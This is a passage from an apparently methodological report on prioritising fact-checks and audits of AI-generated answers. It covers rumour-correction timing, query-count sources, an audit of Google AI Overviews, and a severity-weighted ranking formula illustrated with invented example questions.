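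Early popularity made only a small difference to whether fact-checkers covered a rumour. They covered 14 of the 26 rumours with an above-average number of posts in their first 24 hours (54%), and 49 of the other 109 (45%). The type of claim mattered more: fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. Wack and colleagues think that fact-checkers prefer claims they can easily disprove, which fits interview evidence that many fact-checkers put verifiability first.

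The rumours that fact-checkers covered eventually grew much larger, with a median of 9,613 posts against 1,687 for the rest. Fact-checkers may have been good at predicting which rumours would grow, or they may have waited to see which did. Either way, ranking rumours by their first day's posts would have been a poor way to predict which ones fact-checkers would cover.

The delays look worse in Wack and colleagues' data than in the search data. The median first fact-check appeared four days after the rumour and three days after its peak, when 79% of the posts had gone out. For almost a third of the checked rumours, the first fact-check took more than a week. The 79% is not directly comparable with the earlier 35%, because it counts posts over a three-month election season rather than searches over a year, and election rumours tend to fade quickly. But the 79% is harder to dismiss, because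 Wack and colleagues linked the posts to specific rumours, whereas many searches for "5G" had nothing to do with a rumour.

The length of a fact-checker's delay depends heavily on the point from which it is measured. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023), in *Specious Sites*, used software to follow stories across 1,334 unreliable news websites in 2022 and match them with fact-checks. Measured from the start of the story, the median delay was 49 days for Reuters, 55 for PolitiFact and 83 for the Associated Press. Yet the same checks came only zero to four days after the story's peak, and typically after three to 15 articles. The timing relative to the peak is probably more meaningful, because some stories were as broad as the idea that fraud decided the 2020 election, and a story like that can continue for months before somebody makes a new claim worth checking.

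Community Notes, a feature of X, lets users write corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only when enough people with different points of view rate it as helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examines about 30,000 notes on health and finds a median of 10.4 hours from the misleading post to the first note and another 7.2 hours until the note received a verdict, though nearly 88% of notes never got enough votes for one. That is far quicker than four days, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement was over.

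### Whether a late correction is worse

The delays matter most if a correction works less well once people have seen the claim. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two experiments with 2,683 participants. Everyone read 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and rated their accuracy. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

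Tags shown after the headline worked best. A week later, people who had seen them misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, compared with 8.6% fewer for people who had seen tags alongside the headline. Tags shown before the headline had no consistent effect. Errors rose by 6.6% in the first experiment and fell by 5.7% in the second.

Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after people have made up their minds works as feedback, which is easier to remember. People seem more likely to store both the false claim and the correction, and then forget the correction, than to refuse to change their beliefs. If refusal were the main obstacle, a warning in advance should have worked best, because people would have had no belief to change.

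In these experiments, "after" meant a few seconds later, so the results don't show that fact-checkers can take their time. Everyone in that group also saw the correction, whereas many people who see a rumour will never come across an article correcting it days later. The participants had also just rated each headline, which people scrolling through their phones rarely do. Brashier and colleagues note that a longer gap might help, since delayed feedback sometimes works better, but they didn't test one.

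Other experiments give only modest support. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) found a slight advantage for corrections after exposure in four European Union countries, again with almost no delay. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* also tested warnings before, during and after false headlines, and found that they helped only briefly before political bias returned. The practical reason to publish early is to let more people see the correction, rather than to make it more convincing to each person.

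### Finding questions that nobody has answered

A fact-checker who wants to act early could look for subjects where demand for information is high but the supply of credible information is low, which First Draft called *data deficits*. A data deficit is slightly different from a data void, where a search finds few or no results of any kind. In a data deficit, there may be plenty of results, but they are confusing or wrong.

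First Draft's main example is the disinfectant Dettol. On January 25, 2020, people began asking why the word "coronavirus" was on the back of bottles made before anybody had heard of the new disease. It was there because coronaviruses are a family, and scientists had known about other members for decades. By January 30, the question had turned into a viral claim that Dettol kills the new virus, and the next day *The Sun*, a British tabloid, ran a story repeating it. Africa Check published a fact-check on February 4 and Full Fact on February 17. The first fact-check came ten days after the questions began and five days after the claim had gone viral.

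Fact-checkers can therefore use popular questions as a warning before there is a claim to check. A short explanation of the label on January 26 might have prevented some of the confusion, although nobody can know how many people would have read it.

First Draft and researchers at the University of Sheffield built a prototype dashboard to find such deficits. For each country, the dashboard divided search interest in "coronavirus" by the number of relevant fact-checks. To estimate that number, the team split each fact-check among countries according to the publisher's web traffic, so an article on a site with 70% of its visitors in the United States counted as 0.7 of an American fact-check.

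The dashboard would not have flagged the Dettol question, because its score used a single search term for the whole pandemic. The score could show that a country was short of fact-checks about the coronavirus, but not which ones it needed. The team hoped to track narrower subjects, such as medical treatments, but could not combine several keywords in one Google Trends query. Users could look through lists of top searches for clues. First Draft called the score crude and meant it as a prompt for further investigation.

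Some evidence suggests that falsehoods fill these gaps. Gravino, Prevedello and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand*, compared Italian news and searches from December 2019 to August 2020. They ranked 17 subjects related to the coronavirus by how often people searched for them. False news followed that ranking more closely (a correlation of 0.67) than news in general did (0.52), but with only 17 subjects, the difference could easily be chance. More persuasively, false stories made up a larger share of coronavirus news on days when general coverage poorly matched what people were searching for (a correlation of 0.58). This doesn't show that the mismatch caused the false stories, but it makes unanswered questions a reasonable place to look for them.

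A count of people asking for a check would be a better signal than general searches. X began collecting such requests in June 2024, when it allowed any user to request a Community Note on a post. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compared 558,190 requests with the same number of notes. Posts that users wanted checked averaged 4.8 million views, against 2.2 million for posts that volunteers wrote notes on, so users wanted checks on more prominent posts than the volunteers were choosing.

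Part of that difference arises because the researchers counted every request as a separate observation, so a post with many requests could appear many times. A post that millions of people see will also collect more requests, even if only a tiny share of viewers doubt it. X partly allows for this by considering requests per view as well as total requests when it decides which posts to show its most successful note writers. Pilarski and Pröllochs found that these writers produced notes significantly faster when they were shown the requests.

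## Counting how often people ask an AI system a question

A company that runs an AI system can count the questions in its own records, but everyone else has to rely on summaries, small samples or counts of something slightly different.

### The provider's logs

A provider's logs can record what people typed, when they typed it and how the system replied. They are the only reliable way to tell whether people asked the honey question 40,000 times last month or 4,000. But each company sees only its own users, and a question that is common on one chatbot may be rare on another. The logs also don't show whether anybody believed the answer. Some messages make sense only as part of a conversation, such as "What about when she turns one?" after a question about honey.

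Published usage studies, such as OpenAI's *Signals*, sort messages into categories too broad for choosing what to check. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has a category called "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", where the honey question could fall alongside requests for workout plans. An auditor can learn from such a study that health is a common subject, but not which health questions to test.

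Privacy is a good reason not to publish the messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses conversation histories collected from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The text will not be released publicly, because the events people describe can identify them even after software has removed their names, but academic researchers can apply to see part of it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests whether a model can predict people's demographic characteristics from anonymised chats and search histories.

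Counts are much less sensitive than conversations. A company could publish how many people asked each of the 1,000 most common factual questions without releasing anyone's messages.

### Public samples and substitutes

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators offered people free access to chatbots in return for permission to collect their transcripts. The version used in the Australian study, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025 and records each conversation's date, language and country. It is useful for learning how people word their questions, but those who accepted the offer may not be typical users, and the newest conversations are more than a year old.

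Even a large sample is too small to rank most individual questions. If people asked ChatGPT about honey for a baby 40,000 times a month, that would be about one message in 1.9 million at its mid-2025 volume. A collection of 4.8 million conversations might then contain the question only a handful of times, and chance could easily double or halve that number. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses a newer collection, gathered in February 2026, with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, which might not contain the honey question at all.

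Google Trends draws on data from far more people, but it covers searches rather than chatbot prompts, and people may ask search engines and chatbots different questions. Its figures are also only relative, and organised groups can deliberately inflate public measures of attention.

Wikipedia publishes actual counts of each article's views, but one article can answer hundreds of questions. Views of the article on infant botulism would be a better guide to the honey question than views of the article on honey.

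AI answers may also be making page views less reliable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries reduce traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. When Google answers a question with AI, views of the relevant article may fall even if as many people are asking. Page views would then be least reliable for the questions that AI answers, which are the ones that matter to someone auditing those answers.

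Marketing firms sell estimates of how often people give chatbots particular prompts, mainly to companies that want chatbots to mention their products. A firm typically records what a panel of consenting users types and scales the numbers up. Suppose the panel has 100,000 people and the chatbot has a billion users. If users ask the honey question 40,000 times a month, the panel would ask it about four times. By chance, the panel might ask it twice one month and six times the next, so the firm would report 20,000 and then 60,000 even though the true number hadn't changed. Before relying on such an estimate, an auditor should ask how many real prompts it is based on.

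### Access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act could eventually give outsiders better query counts. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, while Article 40(4) covers internal data, which would include query counts. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers requesting internal data must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" such as a threat to public health or elections, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. National regulators decide whether they qualify.

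The process for requesting internal data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the first day and received a rejection almost four months later. The application failed on five of seven points, including proof that the team's members qualified as researchers and would keep the data secure. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, applied the same week for data on Google's AI summaries. According to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google.

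By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet obtained access. Regulators had still not approved any applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller also said that the catalogues in which companies describe their data were superficial, which leaves applicants guessing what they can ask for.

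ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, the first time it had done so for a chatbot, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), so it is unclear whether researchers will be able to request counts of ordinary chat questions.

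Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the European Commission, in a decision against X, said platforms cannot use their contracts to ban researchers from scraping public data. Auditors may be able to use that right to collect AI answers in bulk, but they still would not know how many other people had asked the same questions.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

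Xu and colleagues had no access to Google's logs, so they used its public list of trending searches. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software downloaded the American list in 19 categories and entered each query into Google. It used a fresh browser each time so earlier searches would not affect the results. When an AI Overview appeared, the software saved it and the pages it cited.

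The software ran 55,393 queries and got an overview for 7,583 of them, an activation rate of 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "is", and 9.5% for the rest. It was 84.3% for "how" and 47.9% for "who". Non-questions were far more common in the sample, so they produced almost two thirds of the overviews, which an auditor who tested only full questions would miss.

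The share of queries that produced overviews also varied by subject, from 3.5% in beauty and fashion to 46.1% in hobbies and leisure. The categories with the most queries were no more likely to produce overviews than the others, so a category's popularity alone is a poor guide to how many people see an AI answer.

The researchers then used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

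| Result | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported, which is different from the share of claims that are false. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so the claim counted as unsupported, but it could still have been true. Even a contradicted claim may be true if the cited page is wrong or out of date. Conversely, if a cited page wrongly said that honey was safe for young babies and the overview repeated it, the claim would count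 as clearly supported.

The method probably counted some supported claims as unsupported. The software did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the software read the cited page. The language model seems to have compared claims with pages well. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98.

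The figure is also a share of claims rather than answers. An average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Neither percentage is an error rate. Finding the error rate would require checking the claims against independent evidence and deciding which errors matter.

### What trending queries leave out

Google's trending list favours searches that are rising, which may not be the ones people make most often over time. Suppose parents search for the honey question about 1,300 times every day. It would never look like a trend, but it would add up to about 475,000 searches a year. A query about a football match might attract 100,000 searches in one evening and almost none afterwards. The match is more likely to make the list, even though Google has nearly five times as many chances to show a wrong answer to the honey question.

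The sample reflects this preference for news. Sport made up 51.4% of the queries and health only 0.5% (278 queries). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent Google searches as a whole, especially rare queries and those not tied to current events.

The 55,393 runs covered only 32,608 different queries, because many queries trended on more than one day. A quarter of the queries appeared on at least two dates, and these accounted for half of all the runs. To see whether the repeats had distorted the results, the researchers reweighted the data so that each query counted equally. If a query ran four times, each run received a weight of 0.25.

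Suppose one query runs nine times without producing an overview, and another runs once and produces one. Counting every run gives an activation rate of 10%, while weighting each query equally gives 50%. In the real data, weighting queries equally raised the activation rate only from 13.7% to 16.0% and barely changed the share of unsupported claims, which went from 11.0% to 10.9%.

This query-balanced figure shows that repeated queries did not drive the main results, but it does not measure the share of the public's searches that produced an overview. Measuring that share would require weighting each query by how often people searched for it. If the first query in the example had 990,000 searches and the second had 10,000, only 1% of searches would have shown an overview.

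### From raw queries to question groups

An auditor can start by removing requests that don't call for factual answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined a sample of 50 conversations between paid volunteers and language models. Most concerned recommendations, feelings, or moral and political questions, and only 12 contained factual claims. Because the sample is so small, the share in the full collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, but the conversations date from before 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems are wrong.

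It is safer to look at the answers as well as the requests before removing anything. A request for a week of meals for a six-month-old doesn't look like a factual question, but a meal plan that includes honey contains a dangerous mistake.

The next step is to merge different wordings of the same question. Xu and colleagues combined queries that differed only in details such as capital letters and spacing, which was enough to identify repeats but left paraphrases separate. If parents ask the same question about honey in 500 different ways, no single wording may be common enough for an auditor to notice.

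A reasonable rule is to put two queries in the same question group if the same answer would be correct for both. "Can babies have honey at six months?" and "honey 6 month old safe" belong together, while "Can my two-year-old have honey?" belongs in another group because its answer is different. Software that groups sentences by similarity may group these incorrectly, so a person should check the largest groups. Counting searches by subject, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did, would be too broad here.

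Some groups of questions need a date or place. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch got several AI Overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor, months after he left office. "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" is always the same question, but an auditor needs to update the correct answer when the government changes.

For a search engine, the auditor then multiplies the number of searches by the activation rate to estimate how many people see an AI answer. It is better to do this separately for different wordings. Suppose people search for the honey question 100,000 times a month:

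| Wording | Searches | Activation rate | AI answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as "honey baby" | 80,000 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Full questions | 20,000 | 65% | 13,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 21% | 21,000 |

At the overall activation rate of 13.7% from Xu and colleagues' study, 100,000 searches would produce only 13,700 AI answers. It is best to measure the rate for the question group itself, on several days. On the day of the Artemis II moon launch, for example, the rate across all trending queries was 32.1%. For chatbots, the rate is usually close to 100%.

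Google shortens long AI overviews until the user clicks "Show more", so some people will not see the whole answer. A mistake near the end therefore probably reaches fewer people than one in the first sentence.

### Why one answer is not enough

The same query can produce a different answer each time. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of results from the same query on different days. In 95.9% of the pairs, Google showed an overview either both times or neither time. But when both results had an overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. The cited pages also changed, so two overviews with eight sources each would typically have shared only about two.

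Answers with different text can state the same facts. An overview can use many different wordings to say that honey is unsafe for babies. Some answers about news events should also change from day to day. To find out whether the system is inconsistent about the facts, an auditor has to compare the claims in the answers rather than the wording.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Someone who asks "How much honey can I give my six-month-old?" assumes that some honey is safe, and a system may answer without correcting that assumption. The answer may also depend on the user's location, settings or earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues searched from one place in the United States with no browsing history, so they could not measure these differences.

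An auditor should collect answers to several common wordings, on different dates and from different accounts. The number needed depends on how rare an error the auditor wants to find. If a system gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, ten independent answers have about a 97% chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong 2% of the time, 40 answers have only about a 55% chance, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%.

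When fact-checkers look into a rumour, one check can usually cover every copy of a false post because the copies all contain the same false statement. An AI system may give different answers to the same question, so finding one correct answer does not show that the next will be correct.

The auditor still needs to research the facts only once, and can then check every answer against the same evidence. Most of the extra work, relative to checking a rumour, is collecting and comparing enough answers.

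## Turning counts into an order of checking

Query volume shows how many people could receive a wrong answer, but not how many do or how much it matters. A fuller ranking estimates the harm that wrong answers to each question group are doing, then compares it with the work needed to check them:

$$\text{Priority} = \frac{\text{query volume} \times \text{activation rate} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{severity weight}}{\text{cost of a check}}$$

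### One term at a time

Query volume comes from the provider's logs or, for outsiders, from an attention signal. The auditor needs to use the same period, such as a week, for every question group.

Multiplying a question group's query count by the activation rate, which matters mainly for search engines, gives the number of AI answers shown. Multiplying that by the group's error rate gives the number of wrong answers. The system's overall error rate is a poor substitute because some questions are much harder than others.

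The severity weight turns the number of wrong answers into an estimate of harm. A weight of 100 means the auditor considers one wrong answer as bad as 100 wrong answers with a weight of 1. The severity weight is the only term that depends mainly on the auditor's values.

Finally, the auditor divides by the amount of work a check takes, usually measured in hours. If the answers to two groups of questions are doing similar harm, the group that takes less work to check comes first.

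The formula assumes that somebody will correct the errors an auditor finds. That is reasonable for a maker checking its own system, but an outside auditor may want to move a group down the list if the maker has ignored similar reports before.

### Six questions in three orders

In this invented example, people put six questions to a chatbot every week. The activation rate is 100%, and every check costs the same.

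| Question | Times asked | Error rate | Wrong answers | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won last night's match? | 2,000,000 | 0.2% | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| How old is this celebrity? | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Does this viral cure work? | 300,000 | 3.5% | 10,500 | 10 | 105,000 |
| Is this viral photo real? | 120,000 | 30% | 36,000 | 3 | 108,000 |
| Can I take these two drugs together? | 8,000 | 15% | 1,200 | 100 | 120,000 |
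| When is the voting deadline? (in a minority language) | 5,000 | 25% | 1,250 | 50 | 62,500 |

The auditor could put them in three different orders:

| Place | By query volume | By wrong answers | By weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match result | Viral photo | Drug interaction |
| 2 | Celebrity's age | Viral cure | Viral photo |
| 3 | Viral cure | Celebrity's age | Viral cure |
| 4 | Viral photo | Match result | Voting deadline |
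| 5 | Drug interaction | Voting deadline | Celebrity's age |
| 6 | Voting deadline | Drug interaction | Match result |

The match result drops from first to last. The drug question produces the fewest wrong answers of the six, but its severity weight alone moves it from fifth to first.

The drug question loses first place if its weight drops below 90. If the weight is halved to 50, the question's weighted harm falls to 60,000 and it drops to fourth. An auditor should therefore publish the weights and show how changing them affects the ranking. In this example, halving or doubling any one weight can change the order within the top four, but the same four questions stay there.

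The time each check takes could change the order again. Suppose a pharmacist needs six hours to check the drug answers, while someone can check the voting deadline on the election authority's website in one. The drug check then addresses 20,000 units of weighted harm per hour and the voting check 62,500, so the voting deadline should come first.

### Similar rankings elsewhere

Social media companies face a similar problem when they decide which posts their staff should review. In 2018, Facebook defined the total impact of harmful content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. Schultz (2018) wrote in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* that views were fairly easy to count, but that the company could not numerically compare the impact of, for example, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. Facebook sorted harms into categories and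 dealt with the worst first.

Meta now ranks posts for human review by severity, by how quickly people are sharing them, and by how likely they are to break its rules. These factors roughly correspond to the severity weight, query volume and error rate. Meta's reviewers used to work mostly through posts that users had reported, and the company says they often spent too much time on minor or clearly acceptable content. Meta is defending its own change of policy, but its account suggests that public demand alone can be a poor way to decide what to check first.

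The likelihood estimates need to be revised regularly. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022) describe how Meta combined several models that predict violations into one score, giving more weight to the more reliable models. The models' relative reliability changed as violations changed. Error rates for AI answers can also go out of date, particularly after the maker updates the system.

American hospitals provide a closer precedent with published numbers. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) combines the rates of about ten complications into one safety score, which affects some hospital payments. AHRQ once weighted each complication only by how common it was. *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research...* (Zrelak, Utter and colleagues, 2022) describes the change to weights that multiply frequency by harm.

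To estimate harm, they compared patients who had a complication with similar patients who did not, and looked for extra deaths, readmissions and days in hospital. They multiplied each extra outcome by a value for how bad it was, with death counting as 1, and added up the results. The figures for bleeding around the time of surgery and for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show the effect:

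| | Bleeding | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 22,792 | 10,600 |
| Average harm per case | 0.057 | 0.310 |
| Cases × harm | about 1,300 | about 3,290 |
| Share of the score by frequency alone | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| Share by frequency and harm | 8.5% | 21.6% |

Sepsis was less than half as common but did about two and a half times as much harm. AI auditors can rarely measure harm this way, because nobody follows up with the people who received a wrong answer. The auditors' severity weights will therefore depend more on judgement.

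### Who should set the severity weights

The hospital score needed some judgement too. When Zrelak and colleagues could not find a published value for how bad an outcome was, they asked three nurses and eight doctors to rank the outcomes. One researcher then converted the rankings into values, guided by outcomes whose values were already known. The team acknowledged that a larger and more varied panel, including patients, would have been more reliable.

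They also tested how much the values mattered by randomly changing each one by up to 15%, and repeated this 1,000 times. More than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. An auditor's list may be less stable. In the six-question example, reducing the drug question's weight by 15% would move it from first to third.

Medical AI research offers another way to set weights. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three doctors independently rated the harm from each possible mistake. A mistake counted as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise it moved down a level. This rule stops one unusually worried rater from making a mistake count as severe, but it may understate some real dangers.

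Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these numbers because slightly different weights gave almost the same ranking of AI systems. This stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. An auditor who wants the weights to represent harm has to ask people how many mild errors they would accept to prevent one severe error.

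More than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An auditor looking only for false statements would miss most of these. If a chatbot's reply about two drugs leaves out a dangerous interaction, the auditor should count it as wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

Giving every wrong answer in a question group the same weight is also a simplification. For *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 AI models 10,000 questions, many deliberately difficult, and had other models score the severity of each error. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but the number of errors fell more slowly for DeepSeek as severity rose. An auditor can allow for such differences by reading the wrong answers and averaging their severity. People should do some of this reading, because a manual audit found that AI judges had overrated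 33.5% of the errors they placed at the middle of the severity scale, compared with 13.7% for human raters.

The maker of an AI system has an interest in setting low weights for the errors the system makes most often. Outside auditors may be tempted to set high weights for subjects that attract publicity or donations. It is better to have a panel set the weights, including both experts on the subject and people who ask such questions. For the voting deadline, those people would be speakers of the minority language. The panel could start from Cunliffe-Jones's harms model, although different people do not always apply it the same way. It should agree on the weights before anyone knows which answers are wrong, so that the results cannot influence them.

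### Starting without error rates

An auditor usually doesn't know the error rates at first, and measuring them precisely for every question group would take most of the time that the ranking is supposed to save. A reasonable start is a small pilot in which the auditor collects perhaps 30 answers for each group, using different wordings and dates, and counts the errors.

Thirty answers can be enough to identify a question the system often gets wrong, but not to show that the system is nearly always right. If the true error rate were 10%, there would be about a 4% chance of getting 30 correct answers in a row. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication divide three by the number of cases to get the upper 95% limit on its risk. Zero errors in 30 answers is therefore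 consistent with an error rate near 10%, and zero in 300 with a rate of about 1%.

Suppose the pilot for the six questions produces the results below. The estimates use the error rate found in the pilot, and the upper limits use the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the pilot.

| Question | Errors in 30 answers | Estimated weighted harm | Upper limit on error rate | Weighted harm at upper limit |
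|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match result | 0 | 0 | 10% | 200,000 |
| Celebrity's age | 0 | 0 | 10% | 90,000 |
| Viral cure | 1 | 100,000 | 15% | 450,000 |
| Viral photo | 9 | 108,000 | 47% | 169,000 |
| Drug interaction | 5 | 133,000 | 32% | 256,000 |
| Voting deadline | 7 | 58,000 | 39% | 98,000 |

Ranking the questions by their upper limits to be safe would put the match result third, ahead of the viral photo, even though the pilot found no errors about the match and nine about the photo. The match's limit is high mainly because so many people ask about it and the auditor has tested so few answers.

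Statisticians have made the same criticism of cautious estimates more generally. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can backfire in later calculations. It says it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use whatever else is known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* says that comparisons can become incoherent if people use a cautious limit for some risks and an ordinary estimate for others.

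A better starting estimate combines the pilot with results from similar questions. Suppose the auditor has found about one error in 200 answers about other sports results, and expects this match to be similar. Adding the pilot's 30 correct answers gives one error in 230, or about 0.4%. The estimated weighted harm is about 8,700, rather than zero or 200,000. The auditor should give the earlier results less weight if the new question is different, for example because the match ended only minutes ago. AHRQ's hospital score similarly moves hospitals with unreliable data closer to the average.

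The upper limits are still useful for deciding where to test more. Suppose the auditor has time to investigate three questions fully. On the pilot's estimates, these would be the drug interaction, the viral photo and the viral cure. The celebrity's age and the voting deadline would not reach the top three even at their upper limits, unless one of the leading estimates is too high. The match result could reach the top three at its upper limit, so it deserves more testing. If 300 answers about the match contain no errors, its upper limit falls to about 20,000 and the auditor can set it aside. The auditor should also test more answers about the viral cure, because one error in 30 answers is very weak evidence for its place in the top three.

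### Objections to multiplying scores

Engineers have used a similar product for decades to decide which possible faults to deal with first. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. This can give a serious fault and a minor one the same priority. In an example from Barsalou (2022), *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, a life-threatening fault rated 10, 6 and 2 scores 120, the same as a barely noticeable fault rated 2, 6 and 10.

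In 2019, American and German car industry bodies introduced a table as an alternative to the product. The table gives the most weight to severity, then frequency, then detection. The life-threatening fault now gets high priority and the barely noticeable one gets low priority. But a fault with a severity of 8 can still get low priority if it almost never happens.

Part of the problem is that a rating of 10 does not mean five times as much danger as a rating of 2. The ratings show only which fault is worse, so their product has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends using real quantities and stating how uncertain they are. The formula for AI answers mostly meets this standard, because question counts and error rates are real quantities. Severity weights meet it only if the panel sets them so that one error with a weight of 10 counts as much as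 five errors with a weight of 2. If the panel just rates questions from 1 to 10 and the auditor multiplies by those ratings, the formula has the same flaw as the engineers' score.

Another objection is that averages can hide a link between who gets wrong answers and how much those answers harm them. Suppose half of the 8,000 people who ask about the two drugs are patients taking both, and the other half are students doing homework. A wrong answer has a weight of 200 for a patient and almost none for a student, so the average is 100. If all 1,200 wrong answers go to patients, perhaps because they describe their symptoms and the system makes more errors on those questions, the weighted harm is 240,000 rather than 120,000. The auditor can correct for this by putting the patients' wording in a separate question group, but must first notice the difference.

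Adding the terms instead of multiplying them could put a very popular question near the top of the ranking even if the system never got it wrong. Multiplication correctly gives that question a score of zero. The software in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* does add weighted scores, for qualities such as harm and public interest, but it does so for people exploring a list of claims, where addition works well.

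Some people will also object to treating 100 wrong match results as equal to one wrong answer about drugs, however carefully a panel chooses the number. An auditor who agrees could reserve part of the budget for the most severe questions and use the formula for the rest. It is unclear which approach prevents more harm. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that tables of frequency and severity were popular but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

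### The case for query volume alone

Ranking by query volume alone avoids many of these difficulties because it requires no pilot, panel or severity weights. If the counts are public, anyone can reproduce the order, and an auditor cannot move a favourite subject up the list by calling it more harmful. The fuller formula has several uncertain terms, so an auditor could probably choose plausible values to get a particular result.

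Simplicity also helps people trust a ranking. Zrelak and colleagues acknowledged that users would find the new hospital score harder to understand than the old one. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* describes earlier research in which fact-checkers distrusted the ranking in a Meta monitoring tool because they could not see how it combined popularity with users' reports.

But a ranking without a severity weight isn't neutral, because it treats a wrong football score as exactly as harmful as wrong advice about drugs, which hardly anyone believes. Leaving out the error rate assumes that the system is equally reliable on every question. Query volume can also be manipulated to some degree. An auditor could move drug interactions up the list by grouping questions about hundreds of drugs together, or move them down by counting each pair of drugs separately.

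A sensible compromise is to publish the order by query volume next to the weighted order, with the value of every term. Readers can then see that the drug question rose from fifth to first because of its severity weight, and work out where it would rank with a different weight. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025) does something similar by listing the harm weight, volume weight and combined weight for each complication in one table. The table also shows why weights need updating, because its harm weights still use data from 2012 and 2013, while its volume figures come from 2020 to 2022.

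## Rarely asked questions and error rates

Ranking claims by popularity makes sense for fact-checkers because somebody already doubts the claims on their list. If 15 of 20 such claims are false, whichever one they check first will probably need correcting, so they can start with the most popular. Auditors who rank questions by query volume, however, start with questions that the AI system mostly answers correctly. If it gets 1% of them wrong, checking its answers to the top 20 will probably turn up no errors.

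Query volume may even steer auditors away from errors, because AI systems tend to be less accurate about subjects that few people look up.

### Accuracy on obscure subjects

Researchers found that older models made more errors on questions about less popular subjects. They used question sets such as PopQA and Head-to-Tail, both from 2023, which contain thousands of questions about subjects of varying popularity. The usual explanation was that the models had not stored the rarer facts.

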